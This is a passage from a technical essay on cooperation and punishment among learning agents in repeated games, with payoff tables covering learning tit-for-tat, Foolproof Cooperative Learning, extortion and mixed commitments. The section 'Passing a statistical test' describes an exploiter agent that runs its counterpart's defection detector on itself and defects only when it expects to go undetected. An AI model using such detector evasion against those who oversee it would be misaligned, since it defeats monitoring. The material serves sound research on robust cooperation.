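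According to the theorem in the draft, two such algorithms form a learning equilibrium and converge to policies that maximise welfare, at least locally. Some of its conditions are mild, such as bounded rewards. Others require that the agents' estimates of the cooperative and punishment policies improve at a guaranteed rate, and that the punishment leave the counterpart worse off than any of the cooperative outcomes would. Clifton and Riché don't analyse when learning algorithms meet these requirements. Two further assumptions restrict the theorem more.

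**Perfect policy monitoring** means that each agent can verify, at every step, whether the counterpart's action is the one its cooperative algorithm would have produced. Seeing the action isn't enough, because a learner usually acts partly at random and many different policies could have produced the same move. An agent would need something like access to the counterpart's policy parameters and random draws. With that access it would never raise a false alarm, so permanent punishment would not harm a pair of cooperators. The theorem therefore covers forgiveness only in settings where false alarms, one reason to forgive, don't occur.

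**Uniform ergodicity** is stronger than the ergodicity that Peysakhovich and Lerer assume, because it also requires the influence of the starting state to fade at a guaranteed speed. Its influence on the state t steps later is at most $K\gamma^t$, with the same K and the same γ below 1 for all policies the players might follow. If K is 1 and γ is 0.9, a policy's average reward over 1,000 steps differs from its long-run average by at most about 1 per cent of the reward range. Under this assumption, nothing that happens in one block can do lasting damage. Clifton and Riché call the assumption unrealistic, and "perhaps the most important shortcoming" for applying their framework to real-world agents.

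### Why limited punishment is harder to justify

With a permanent punishment, the punisher may need a million steps to learn how to punish, and the game may take a million more to settle into its new pattern, without affecting the average reward over an endless game. A punishment that lasts one block has to hurt the counterpart within that block. The agent must learn a good enough punishment policy in $M_b$ steps, and $N_b$ must be long enough for the actual average reward to come close to that policy's long-run value. The theorem therefore requires guaranteed rates of learning and of forgetting.

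The draft's proof also fails to account for a counterpart that defects again after each punishment, so that its gains recur for as long as the punishments do. In the proof, the counterpart earns no more than a cooperative player would in each block where the agent cooperates, which leaves out the gain from defecting. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, this omission happens to be harmless, because a counterpart that defects throughout every other block averages (5 + 1)/2 = 3 when neighbouring blocks are about equally long, the same as it would get by cooperating. But if mutual defection paid 2 instead of 1, the same counterpart would average 3.5, and the algorithms would not be in equilibrium even though the theorem's stated assumptions could all hold.

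Two blocks of punishment would bring that average back down to 3. So the construction can be repaired, but it needs a condition on how long punishment lasts, like the one for punishers that defect for k rounds.

### Learning tit-for-tat

The agents in the June draft's experiments see the counterpart's actions and rewards but, without perfect policy monitoring, have to infer what it is learning. The draft calls this approach learning tit-for-tat. Clifton and Riché developed it further in *Towards cooperation in learning games* (October 2020). The agent in that paper updates four estimates during play.

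- The cooperative network learns from the sum of both players' rewards, and the agent follows it by default.
- The punishment network learns from the counterpart's reward with the sign reversed. It tries to make the counterpart's reward as low as possible and gives no weight to the agent's own.
- The cooperative model of the counterpart predicts how it would act if it too were learning to maximise the sum of rewards. The agent cannot know how much the counterpart explores, so it tries several levels of randomness and keeps the one that best explains the counterpart's actions.
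- The unrestricted model of the counterpart is a network that simply learns to imitate its actions, without any assumption about what it is trying to achieve.

At the end of each episode, which lasts 20 steps, the agent compares how well the two models predicted the counterpart's recent actions. The statistic is

$$\Delta=\bar L^C-\bar L^D,$$

where $\bar L^C$ is the average log probability that the cooperative model gave to those actions, and $\bar L^D$ is the average under the unrestricted model. A negative value means that the cooperative model predicted the actions less well.

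A small negative Δ could be due to chance, so the agent estimates the uncertainty by bootstrapping. It draws many random samples, with replacement, from its record of log probabilities and calculates Δ for each. It then takes the value below which a fraction q of the results lie, averages this with the values from recent episodes for stability, and punishes if the average is below zero. This means that about 95 per cent of the resampled differences must be negative before the agent punishes when q is 0.95, compared with about 55 per cent when q is 0.55.

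Suppose that the resampled differences follow a bell curve around −0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.10, and ignore the averaging over episodes.

| Cutoff q | Value at that cutoff | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | −0.09 | Punishes |
| 0.75 | −0.03 | Punishes |
| 0.95 | +0.06 | Cooperates |

A higher q therefore makes the agent more lenient. It doesn't affect the length of a punishment, which is always one episode.

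Equally short routes to a coin can still cause false alarms. Their estimated values differ slightly by chance, and a counterpart that explores little would be expected to always take the route with the highest estimate. Clifton and Riché prevent these false alarms by treating actions with nearly equal values as equally good. In the June draft, they instead encouraged the learners to keep their policies random, and reported that this took a fair amount of tuning to get the results they wanted.

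Two copies of the agent could also start punishing each other for punishing. To prevent this, an agent announces when it is punishing. The other copy then doesn't retaliate and leaves the episode out of its evidence. This works like standing in contrite tit-for-tat, but the agent takes the announcement on trust, so a counterpart that falsely announced a punishment could defect without any response.

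### Self-play and the cost of punishing a naive learner

Clifton and Riché tested learning tit-for-tat in Coins and in a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 0, −1, −2 and −3 plus a little random noise. With q at 0.95, two copies converged to full cooperation in both games. In the prisoner's dilemma, they also paired agents with different cutoffs, and every pairing ended with average payoffs within about 0.03 of −1, the reward for mutual cooperation. In Coins, two selfish learners, the June draft's baseline, never learned to cooperate.

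The agent also detected and punished a naive learner, which maximises its own reward with a standard algorithm. In the June experiments, this ended in mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma, which gives each side −2. In Coins, the naive learner earned less than learners did in self-play, but Clifton and Riché report "very low payoffs" for the punisher as well. They find this unsurprising, since the punishments that support equilibria in ordinary repeated games can also lower both sides' payoffs.

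The naive learner never learned to cooperate, although Lerer and Peysakhovich's forgiving agent had taught a selfish learner to do so in Coins. The timing of punishment may explain the difference. Learning tit-for-tat punishes a defection in a later episode, but a standard learner usually counts rewards only up to the end of the current episode, so it can't connect the punishment to the defection. Morri and colleagues' agent, which checks for defection at every step, did get a standard learner to cooperate.

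In a learning game, though, the threat can work without teaching the counterpart anything, because it is meant to influence the other principal, who should foresee that a selfish algorithm will fare badly and deploy a cooperative one instead. If the other principal has already deployed a selfish algorithm that can't learn from punishment, the threat has failed, and carrying it out lowers the punisher's own payoff, as happened to grim trigger in Axelrod's tournament.

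The principals also have to agree on a welfare function and a class of algorithms, because learning tit-for-tat treats a counterpart as cooperative only if it appears to use a known kind of algorithm to maximise the same welfare function. It could therefore treat an agent designed to cooperate as uncooperative if that agent used a different algorithm. A better learning algorithm seems unlikely to remove the need for such agreements entirely, because Loftin (2022) proved that no algorithm is guaranteed to learn to cooperate with another adaptive agent, even one known to be cooperative in a reasonable sense. Clifton and Riché propose that principals make these agreements before deployment. They add that principals might misstate their agents' rewards to obtain a more favourable cooperative policy, much as player 2 does in Brafman and Tennenholtz's example, and they leave this problem open.

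### Foolproof Cooperative Learning

A year earlier, Jacq, Perolat and colleagues (2019), in *Foolproof Cooperative Learning*, had built a learning equilibrium with limited punishments by letting the agents observe and communicate much more. Each agent learns what every player earns when all cooperate ($V^c$), the most a player could earn by defecting while the others cooperate ($V^d$), and the most it could earn while all the others try to minimise its reward ($V^r$). After a defection, the others retaliate for

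$$K=\left\lceil\frac{V^d-V^c}{V^c-V^r}\right\rceil$$

repetitions of the game and then cooperate again. The brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. This is the condition on length that Clifton and Riché's theorem lacks. If mutual defection pays 2 in the running example, K is (5 − 3)/(3 − 2) = 2.

Jacq and colleagues describe their algorithm as converging to tit-for-tat behaviour, although it counts its retaliations instead of waiting for the offender to cooperate. They avoid permanent retaliation because a selfish learner may be defecting only because it is still exploring, and limited retaliation gives it a chance to discover the benefits of cooperating. This reason does not depend on errors, so it holds even when detection is perfect, but only if the counterpart is still learning.

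Their theorem applies to symmetric games that restart again and again. It also requires a lot of information.

| | Foolproof Cooperative Learning | Learning tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|
| Other players' actions and rewards | Visible | Visible |
| Other players' exploration | Announced through a shared random seed | Estimated from their actions |
| Punishment | Coordinated among all the other players | Announced to the counterpart |
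| Games | Symmetric, any number of players | Two players |

Cooperating agents share a seed, so each knows when the others are exploring and doesn't mistake an experiment for a defection. Because the game is symmetric, the players can share gains by taking turns. In one variant of the prisoner's dilemma, a player that defects on a cooperator gets 10 and the cooperator gets −3, while mutual cooperation gives each only −1. The agents cooperate by alternating the two roles, for an average of 3.5 each.

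Jacq and colleagues tested Foolproof Cooperative Learning against Q-learning and policy gradient, another standard method, in small matrix and grid games. Neither ever scored higher against the algorithm than a second copy of it did. In their ordinary prisoner's dilemma, K is 1, which leaves a defector exactly as well off as a cooperator. They found that adding one retaliation to the number the formula requires made the agents considerably more robust to selfish learners.

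They also tried a game in which three players can share a cake, rob it or poison it. If all three share, each gets 1/3, and a player that robs while the others share gets 1/2. Two players can ensure that the third gets nothing by poisoning the cake. A Q-learner facing two copies of Foolproof Cooperative Learning learned to share. Morri and colleagues note that the method mostly prevents exploitation by a standard learner but induces cooperation only when several copies play together.

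The guarantee holds against one deviating player at a time, and Jacq and colleagues leave open what happens if several defect together. The guarantee also depends on the announced exploration times. Without them, an agent has to judge from behaviour alone whether an odd move was an experiment or a defection, as learning tit-for-tat does. A counterpart that knows how the agent makes this judgement can try to defect only when the evidence will be too weak for the agent to conclude that it defected. Clifton and Riché built an exploiter that does this by running the agent's test on its own behaviour.

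## How forgiving punishers are exploited

An agent that knows which defections a forgiving punisher will leave unpunished, or punish only lightly, can exploit it by committing only those. How it does this depends on whether the punisher is forgiving in how much evidence it needs, in how severe, long or likely its punishment is, or in how readily it adapts.

### Waiting for a second defection

Tit-for-two-tats defects only after its counterpart has defected twice in a row. A single error therefore never starts a cycle of retaliation, but a counterpart can also defect every other round without being punished. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, that counterpart alternates between 5 and 3, an average of 4, while tit-for-two-tats alternates between 0 and 3, an average of 1.5. Because it is never punished, the counterpart does better this way than by always cooperating, whatever the discount factor.

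Tit-for-two-tats would have won Axelrod's first tournament, but nobody submitted it, even though prospective contestants had received it as the sample program. *More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980) reports that entrants to the second tournament could learn from the results of the first, and that they drew different lessons. The biologist John Maynard Smith submitted tit-for-two-tats, which came 24th of 63. David Gladstein submitted TESTER, a program that looks for lenient opponents.

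Axelrod-Python's *Source code for axelrod.strategies.axelrod_second* reconstructs TESTER's rule from the original program. TESTER defects in the first round. If the opponent ever defects, TESTER cooperates once as an apology, then plays tit-for-tat. Otherwise it cooperates in rounds two and three, then alternates between defecting and cooperating. Over 151 rounds, the tournament's average game length, the rule produces these totals.

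| Opponent | Opponent's total | TESTER's total |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 452 | 452 |
| Tit-for-two-tats | 228 | 603 |

Steady cooperation would give each side 453. Tit-for-tat loses one point to TESTER and tit-for-two-tats loses about half its score.

TESTER came 46th, and 36th when Knight and colleagues reran the tournament, because its attempts at exploitation often brought punishment that outweighed the gains. It still mattered to how other rules ranked, since a rule's scores against TESTER and four other entries explained about 96 per cent of the variation in overall scores in the reruns. TESTER also lost points by opening every game with a test, which it needed because its opponent was unknown. If the opponent is known to be tit-for-two-tats, an exploiter can skip the test, so TESTER's low rank is weak evidence of how safe lenient rules are once their design is public.

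### Passing a statistical test

Learning tit-for-tat also punishes only after it has evidence of defection, and Clifton and Riché's exploiter takes advantage of this by running the punisher's test on itself. The exploiter trains a cooperative network and a selfish one. It also keeps two models of how its own actions would look to the punisher, one with the assumption that it is cooperating and one without. It follows the cooperative network when it predicts that the test would detect a defection, and the selfish network otherwise.

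The exploiter must assume a value for the punisher's cutoff q to run the test. A higher q means a more lenient punisher. The table shows average payoffs per step over 4,000 steps of the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 0, −1, −2 and −3. The punisher's payoff comes first, and the standard errors are at most 0.1.

| Punisher's cutoff | Against the same cutoff | Against an exploiter that assumes 0.95 |
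|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | −1.28, −1.20 | −0.91, −1.81 |
| 0.75 | −1.13, −1.10 | −1.21, −1.35 |
| 0.95 | −1.11, −1.11 | −1.41, −0.98 |

When the exploiter correctly assumes a cutoff of 0.95, it gains 0.13 per step over what a second copy of the punisher would have earned, and the punisher loses 0.30. The gain is small compared with the standard errors, but the loss is clearer. If the punisher is using the stricter cutoff of 0.55 instead, the exploiter defects too often and ends up close to −2, the payoff for mutual defection. However, two agents that both use the strict cutoff earn less with each other than two lenient ones do. No single cutoff is best in every pairing, which is one reason to draw it at random.

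In longer runs, the exploitation stopped, and the punisher and the exploiter converged to mutual cooperation in both the prisoner's dilemma and Coins, even when the exploiter knew the cutoff. Clifton and Riché suggest that the exploiter eventually expected punishment for any defection. One possible reason is that both players explore less as they learn, so a selfish move becomes harder to disguise as exploration.

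This exploiter is also short-sighted, because it checks only whether the test would catch it now and does not plan a sequence of defections. A counterpart trained to maximise its total reward against the punisher might do better, so these losses are best read as a lower bound on how exploitable the punisher is.

### Mild punishments

The agent that Wang and colleagues built responds to a defector with a policy slightly more cooperative than the one it detects. Suppose an agent does this in the prisoner's dilemma by cooperating with a probability that is higher than its counterpart's by a margin m, up to a maximum of 1. A counterpart that cooperates with probability 1 − m still gets full cooperation in return. Its average payoff is

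$$3(1-m)+5m=3+2m,$$

and the agent's is 3(1 − m). With m at 0.1, the counterpart gets 3.2 and the agent 2.7.

An exploiter gains nothing by defecting more often than the agent's margin of forgiveness allows, because each further defection lowers the agent's cooperation by the same amount. The mild response therefore deters large-scale defection. But the margin that lets two such agents return to cooperation after a misunderstanding also lets an exploiter keep defecting within it permanently.

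### Punishments that end

Lerer and Peysakhovich note that in an endless game, approximate Markov tit-for-tat "will get exploited an infinite number of times" because it always returns to cooperation. If the agent punishes each defection for two rounds, a counterpart that always defects gets 5, 1 and 1 in every three rounds, an average of 2.33 per round. The agent gets 0, 1 and 1, an average of 0.67.

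The counterpart would earn more by cooperating, but the agent earns less than the 1 per round it would get by always defecting. This loss matters if the counterpart cannot learn, or if its principal will accept a lower payoff to harm the agent.

Lerer and Peysakhovich suggest a remedy in a footnote, without testing it: the agent could raise α, the multiple of the counterpart's gain that a punishment must exceed, each time it punishes. Suppose α starts at 1 and doubles with every punishment, and δ is 0.9. Each defection gains 2, and k rounds of mutual defection cost the counterpart

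$$2\cdot\frac{1-0.9^k}{1-0.9}=20\,(1-0.9^k).$$

| Punishment | α | Cost must exceed | Rounds needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Third | 4 | 8 | 5 |
| Fourth | 8 | 16 | 16 |
| Fifth | 16 | 32 | No number is enough |

Even permanent defection causes a loss of only 20, so an agent following this schedule would never cooperate again after the fifth offence. It would lose very little to a persistent defector, who gets only five free defections.

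However, false alarms also count as offences. If one occurs in every hundred rounds of cooperation, two innocent players reach the fifth offence after about 500 such rounds, and escalation then becomes a delayed grim trigger. A designer could lower α again after a long stretch of good behaviour, but an exploiter could cooperate for that long and then defect again. The damage would be limited, because the exploiter would have to cooperate for most of the game.

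### A known rate of forgiveness

Generous tit-for-tat forgives each defection with probability g. A counterpart that always defects therefore gets 5 with probability g and 1 otherwise, an average of 1 + 4g per round, while the agent averages 1 − g. A counterpart that defects every other round finds the agent cooperating each time it defects. It averages (5 + 3g)/2 per round, and the agent averages (5 − 2g)/2. The table lists the counterpart's payoff first.

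| g | Counterpart always defects | Counterpart defects every other round |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00, 1.00 | 2.50, 2.50 |
| 1/3 | 2.33, 0.67 | 3.00, 2.17 |
| 1/2 | 3.00, 0.50 | 3.25, 2.00 |
| 2/3 | 3.67, 0.33 | 3.50, 1.83 |
| 1 | 5.00, 0.00 | 4.00, 1.50 |

These payoffs match the two limits on generosity given earlier, which are 1/2 against constant defection and 1/3 against a counterpart that cooperates between defections. A designer who checks the agent only against constant defection could therefore make it too generous.

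When g is exactly 1/3, a counterpart that alternates between cooperating and defecting gets 3 per round, the same as one that always cooperates. The counterpart is therefore indifferent between the two, but the agent loses 0.83 per round if the counterpart alternates. If g is slightly lower, the counterpart earns more by always cooperating than by alternating.

Generous tit-for-tat has an advantage over tit-for-two-tats because a counterpart that knows how often it forgives still cannot predict which defections it will forgive. Knight and colleagues combined Axelrod's second tournament with the entries from a later one by Stewart and Plotkin, and generous tit-for-tat with g at about 1/3 came third, one place above tit-for-tat. The margin was tiny (2.819 against 2.812 points per round), and the field was largely cooperative, with few entries designed to exploit generous tit-for-tat.

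### Extorting an agent that adapts

An agent can also be forgiving in the sense that it keeps looking for the best reply to its counterpart and doesn't hold past behaviour against it. In *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, Press and Dyson (2012) showed how to exploit such an agent with a method they called extortion.

An extortioner needs to remember only the previous round. Let c be 1 if it cooperated in that round and 0 if it defected, and let p be the probability that it cooperates next. Over a long game, the average of p equals the average of c, because both measure how often the extortioner cooperates. The extortioner sets p after each of the four possible outcomes so that

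$$p-c=\varphi\big[(x-1)-\chi(y-1)\big],$$

where x and y are the payoffs that it and its counterpart have just received, and φ is a positive number small enough to keep every p between 0 and 1. The left-hand side averages zero, so the right-hand side must too. The long-run average payoffs then satisfy

$$\bar x-1=\chi(\bar y-1),$$

whatever the counterpart does. If χ is 3, the extortioner's gain over mutual defection is always three times the counterpart's.

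With χ = 3 and φ = 1/26, the extortioner cooperates with probability 11/13 after mutual cooperation, 1/2 after it cooperated and its counterpart defected, 7/26 after it defected and its counterpart cooperated, and 0 after mutual defection. The long-run averages against four counterparts are as follows.

| Counterpart | Extortioner | Counterpart's own payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Always defects | 1.00 | 1.00 |
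| Tit-for-tat | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Generous tit-for-tat, g = 1/3 | 2.62 | 1.54 |
| Always cooperates | 3.73 | 1.91 |

A counterpart that adapts to raise its own payoff will move towards full cooperation, which earns it 1.91, the most it can get against the extortioner. The extortioner then earns 3.73, more than the 3 it would get from mutual cooperation. Against tit-for-tat and its generous version, the extortioner earns less than 3 and would do better to cooperate. These rules are safe from profitable extortion because they do not adapt, but they also earn little while the extortioner persists.

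Most tournament entries also follow fixed rules, so extortion can exploit few of them. In the combined field that Knight and colleagues ran, zero-determinant strategies, the wider family that includes extortion, were spread across the ranking, and a generous variant won.

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, found that neural networks can learn to extort others and can also be extorted. They first trained an agent in 100-round prisoner's dilemmas against counterparts with randomly chosen fixed strategies. The agent learned to identify the kind of counterpart from the moves and switch to the best reply within the same game. The network's weights didn't change during a game, so it adapted only by using the growing record of moves it took as input, which is called in-context learning.

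Weis and colleagues then froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to exploit the way the first agent adapted, pushing it into cooperating on unfair terms. When two such extortioners trained against each other, they ended up cooperating. Within each game, each one's pressure made the other more cooperative, and training then reinforced the change.

The same thing happened without these separate stages when learning agents played half their games against each other and half against random fixed strategies, and two different training methods both led to cooperation. When agents were told whom they were facing, or trained only against each other, they ended in mutual defection. These agents had no need to infer their counterpart's strategy, so they did not learn to adapt within a game, and other agents had no adaptation to exploit through extortion.

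Vulnerability to extortion thus helped bring about cooperation here, which is an argument against simply removing it. But the result depends on both sides continuing to learn between games. If one principal deploys an extortioner that no longer learns, an adaptive agent's best reply is still to give in, and only the adaptive agent is under pressure to change. The experiments also covered only the prisoner's dilemma, where it is clear what cooperation means.

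### Flexibility about what counts as fair

In other games, principals may disagree about which cooperative outcome to aim for. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) studies a game in which two players get nothing unless they choose the same option. If both choose B, one gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both choose S, they get 2 each. A welfare function that adds up the payoffs favours B, while an egalitarian one favours S. If each agent insists on a different function, they choose different options and get nothing.

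One remedy is a version of approximate Markov tit-for-tat that accepts a set of welfare functions instead of a single one. When the agent detects that its counterpart is following a different function, it picks again at random from its own set. It punishes only behaviour that fits none of the functions it recognises as cooperative. This also prevents some mistaken punishments. In a variant of Coins, the original single-function agent had punished an honest disagreement about fairness as defection. In the matching game, agents failed to coordinate only when their sets had no welfare function in common.

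However, an agent that accepts both functions will end up following whichever one an inflexible counterpart insists on. We consider the four ways the two principals could set up their agents, ignoring the few rounds the agents need to find an agreement. Player 1 prefers B and player 2 prefers S.

| | Player 2 flexible | Player 2 insists on S |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 flexible | 3, 1.5 on average | 2, 2 |
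| Player 1 insists on B | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

Each principal does best to insist when the other is flexible, and to be flexible when the other insists. If both insist, both get the worst result. Stastny and colleagues describe this as a fundamental trade-off between exploitability and robust cooperation. Harsher punishment does not remove the trade-off, because insisting on S is not defection by any standard the flexible agent holds. A principal could refuse to reward inflexibility, but its agent would then fail to cooperate with counterparts that are inflexible for honest reasons.

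### Adapting to some counterparts and punishing others

*Balancing Adaptability and Non-exploitability in Repeated Games* (DiGiovanni and Tewari, 2022) partly addresses both extortion and inflexible bargaining. Its algorithm, LAFF, assumes that the counterpart belongs to one of several known classes, but not which one. LAFF has a sub-algorithm for each class and searches among them during play. It switches to a punishment policy if it finds evidence that the counterpart is exploiting it, meaning that the counterpart's algorithm leaves LAFF no way to earn more than a "fair" value.

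LAFF's guarantee is about regret, which is how far a player's total reward falls short of a benchmark. The benchmark here depends on the counterpart's class. Against every counterpart that is not exploitative, LAFF's regret is sublinear, meaning it grows more slowly than the number of rounds. For example, if regret were 100 after 10,000 rounds and 1,000 after a million, the average shortfall would have dropped from 0.01 to 0.001 per round. Against an exploitative counterpart, LAFF guarantees that the counterpart's own regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds. The counterpart keeps getting a fixed amount less per round than it could have, so a principal that foresees this has no incentive to deploy it.

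LAFF improves on an agent that simply adapts, because an exploiter no longer gains from extortion in the long run. As with learning tit-for-tat, the threat works only if it influences the principal that chooses the algorithm, and LAFF may still get a poor payoff against an exploiter that someone deploys anyway. The guarantee also covers only the classes of counterpart that the designer has included, and it offers little assurance in short games, where an exploiter may gain before LAFF has enough evidence. Because LAFF needs a value it treats as fair, two agents with different ideas of fairness could each classify the other as an exploiter.

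## Choosing the punisher at random

An exploiter has to fit its defections to the punisher it expects. In the running example, alternating between defection and cooperation earns 4 per round against tit-for-two-tats, but only 2.5 against tit-for-tat and 0.5 against grim trigger. A principal can therefore draw its punisher at random and hide the result, so that the exploiter sometimes plans for the wrong punisher.

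### How a hidden draw deters an exploiter

Suppose a principal deploys tit-for-two-tats with probability λ and grim trigger otherwise. A counterpart that alternates throughout the game averages

$$4\lambda+0.5(1-\lambda),$$

which is more than the 3 it would get by cooperating only if λ is above 5/7. Two chances in seven of meeting grim trigger are therefore enough to deter it. If the second punisher is tit-for-tat, λ can be at most 1/3, because tit-for-tat costs the exploiter less and so has to turn up more often. (A counterpart that changes its behaviour after the first retaliation can limit its losses, and deterring it may take a larger share of harsh punishers.)

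In the other five games out of seven, the principal gets the benefits of leniency. With a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm in each round and δ = 0.99, grim trigger averages about 2.0, while tit-for-two-tats loses almost nothing to isolated errors, so the mixture averages about 2.7. But the two-round punisher described earlier averages 2.96 under these conditions and deters defection without mixing. Mixing is useful mainly when a principal has no single punisher that is both tolerant of errors and hard to exploit. Learned punishers often lack this combination because their detectors need time to gather evidence.

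The counterpart may know the probabilities, and needs some idea of them for deterrence to work, but it must not know which punisher was drawn. If it did, it would alternate against tit-for-two-tats and cooperate with grim trigger. The principal would then average 1.5 in the five games out of seven that use tit-for-two-tats and 3 in the two that use grim trigger, or about 1.9 overall. When the counterpart can see the draw, the principal's expected payoff is the weighted average of what it would get from each punisher separately, so it can never beat the best of them.

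### The best mixture to commit to

In game theory, a leader is a player that commits to a strategy before the other responds, and a Stackelberg strategy is the best strategy for it to commit to. The best mixed commitment can be much better than the best pure one and is never worse, because a pure commitment is a mixture that gives one strategy a probability of 1. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (2017) gives the example of rock-paper-scissors, where announcing "rock" is a bad idea but announcing that you will play each move with probability 1/3 does no harm.

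Conitzer and Sandholm showed in 2006 how to find the leader's best mixture. For each reply the counterpart could make, the leader considers the mixtures that make that reply the counterpart's best one, and finds which of them gives the leader the highest payoff. Each of these searches is a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. The leader then compares the results and uses the mixture with the highest payoff. This method takes polynomial time, whereas computer scientists know of no polynomial-time method for finding even one Nash equilibrium of a general two-player game.

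Committing also leaves the leader no worse off than playing an equilibrium. *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2010) proved that the leader's possible payoffs, taken as a set, are at least as high as its Nash equilibrium payoffs. The main complication is that the best mixture often leaves the counterpart indifferent between a reply that suits the leader and one that doesn't, so the leader may have to shift its probabilities slightly to break the tie.

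None of this determines how much a mixture gains. Letchford, Korzhyk and Conitzer (2014), in *On the value of commitment*, introduced a measure of that gain, the mixed versus pure commitment ratio. For punishers that learn, the gain depends on payoffs that have to be measured.

### Clifton and Riché's payoff table

Clifton and Riché measured payoffs for learning tit-for-tat. One principal chooses its punisher's cutoff q (higher is more lenient), and the other chooses either learning tit-for-tat or the exploiter described earlier, with a cutoff of its own. They play Clifton and Riché's prisoner's dilemma, where both players get −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection. Each cell shows the average payoffs per step over 4,000 steps and ten runs, with the punisher's payoff first.

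| Counterpart | Punisher with q = 0.55 | Punisher with q = 0.75 | Punisher with q = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning tit-for-tat, 0.55 | −1.28, −1.20 | −1.44, −0.97 | −1.21, −1.06 |
| Learning tit-for-tat, 0.75 | −0.97, −1.48 | −1.13, −1.10 | −1.12, −1.10 |
| Learning tit-for-tat, 0.95 | −0.98, −1.38 | −1.09, −1.13 | −1.11, −1.11 |
| Exploiter, assumes 0.55 | −1.03, −1.41 | −1.19, −1.11 | −1.20, −1.06 |
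| Exploiter, assumes 0.75 | −1.06, −1.43 | −1.25, −1.11 | −1.27, −1.03 |
| Exploiter, assumes 0.95 | −0.91, −1.81 | −1.21, −1.35 | −1.41, −0.98 |

Most of these options can be eliminated. The punisher does better with a cutoff of 0.55 than with 0.75 against every counterpart, so it never uses 0.75. With that option removed, a counterpart using learning tit-for-tat always does better with a cutoff of 0.55 than with either of the others. The exploiter that assumes 0.55 can also be eliminated, because it does worse than this strict version of learning tit-for-tat against the strict punisher and only ties with it against the lenient one, where another exploiter beats both.

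The exploiter that assumes 0.75 is eliminated by a narrow margin. A counterpart would earn more against both remaining punishers if it instead used strict learning tit-for-tat 62.4 per cent of the time and the exploiter that assumes 0.95 otherwise, but the gain would be less than 0.001.

That leaves a lenient punisher (0.95) and a strict one (0.55) on one side, and strict learning tit-for-tat and the exploiter that assumes 0.95 on the other. No pair of pure choices is an equilibrium, because the best replies form a cycle. The exploiter is the best reply to the lenient punisher, the strict punisher is the best reply to the exploiter, strict learning tit-for-tat is the best reply to the strict punisher, and the lenient punisher is the best reply to strict learning tit-for-tat.

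Both sides therefore have to mix. Let x be the probability of the lenient punisher. The counterpart is indifferent between its two options when

$$-1.06x-1.20(1-x)=-0.98x-1.81(1-x),$$

which gives x = 0.61/0.69, or about 0.88. Against the lenient punisher, exploiting gains 0.08 over strict learning tit-for-tat, and against the strict punisher it loses 0.61. A strict punisher in about one game out of eight cancels the gain.

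Let y be the probability that the counterpart uses learning tit-for-tat. The punisher is indifferent when

$$-1.21y-1.41(1-y)=-1.28y-0.91(1-y),$$

which gives y = 0.50/0.57, also about 0.88. That the two numbers agree is a coincidence. The expected payoffs are −1.23 for the punisher and −1.08 for the counterpart, and Clifton and Riché report the same probabilities and payoffs as the table's only Nash equilibrium.

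They do not analyse what happens if the first principal commits to a choice and the second responds, but we can calculate this too from their table.

| Commitment | Counterpart's best reply | Punisher's payoff | Counterpart's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.55 | Learning tit-for-tat, 0.55 | −1.28 | −1.20 |
| Always 0.75 | Learning tit-for-tat, 0.55 | −1.44 | −0.97 |
| Always 0.95 | Exploiter, assumes 0.95 | −1.41 | −0.98 |
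| 0.95 with probability 0.88, otherwise 0.55 | Learning tit-for-tat, 0.55 | −1.22 | −1.08 |

The last row shows the best mixture. A mixture that makes one of the exploiters the best reply yields at most −1.25, and no mixture makes any of the remaining three counterparts the best reply. If the second principal could see the draw, the mixture in the last row would yield only −1.39, which is worse than always using the strict punisher.

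### Why zero-sum reasoning gives the wrong weights

In a two-player zero-sum game, the mixture with the best worst case, an equilibrium mixture and the best mixture to commit to all give the designer the same payoff, by the minimax theorem. The mixture with the best worst case is also an equilibrium strategy and an optimal commitment, so the designer needs to know only its own payoffs. This does not hold when the counterpart's gain differs from the punisher's loss, as these calculations from the table show.

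| Probability of the lenient punisher | Payoff against learning tit-for-tat, 0.55 | Payoff against exploiter, assumes 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.28 | −0.91 |
| 0.65, the best worst case | −1.23 | −1.23 |
| 0.88, the equilibrium and best commitment | −1.22 | −1.35 |

The equilibrium probability of 0.88 makes the counterpart indifferent, so it depends only on the counterpart's payoffs, not on how much an exploiter would hurt the punisher. The mixture makes exploitation unprofitable, but if the other principal deploys the exploiter anyway, the punisher gets −1.35, which is worse than any result it could get by always using the strict cutoff.

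The other principal might well do so, because at a probability of 0.88 it loses only about 0.003 per step by exploiting. At 0.65, this exploiter loses about 0.16 compared with learning tit-for-tat, and even the most successful exploiter loses 0.06. The punisher gives up less than 0.02 for this extra deterrence. A designer who isn't sure that the other principal has calculated correctly, or estimates the payoffs the same way, should therefore use the strict punisher more often than in the equilibrium.

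Part of the simpler theory still holds in some games that are not zero-sum. In security games, a defender chooses which targets to guard and an attacker chooses which to attack. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* describes a result by Korzhyk and colleagues that, under a minor assumption, every best mixed commitment for the defender is also an equilibrium strategy. The defender then doesn't need to know whether the attacker has learned the defender's probabilities. The game in the table has almost the same property, since the equilibrium and the best commitment both give the lenient punisher a probability of about 0.88.

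### How much the mixture is worth

The best mixture earns about 0.06 more per step than the best pure commitment, but the standard errors of the payoffs are as high as 0.1. Even if the payoffs were exact, this gain would be small compared with the difference of 1 between mutual cooperation and mutual defection.

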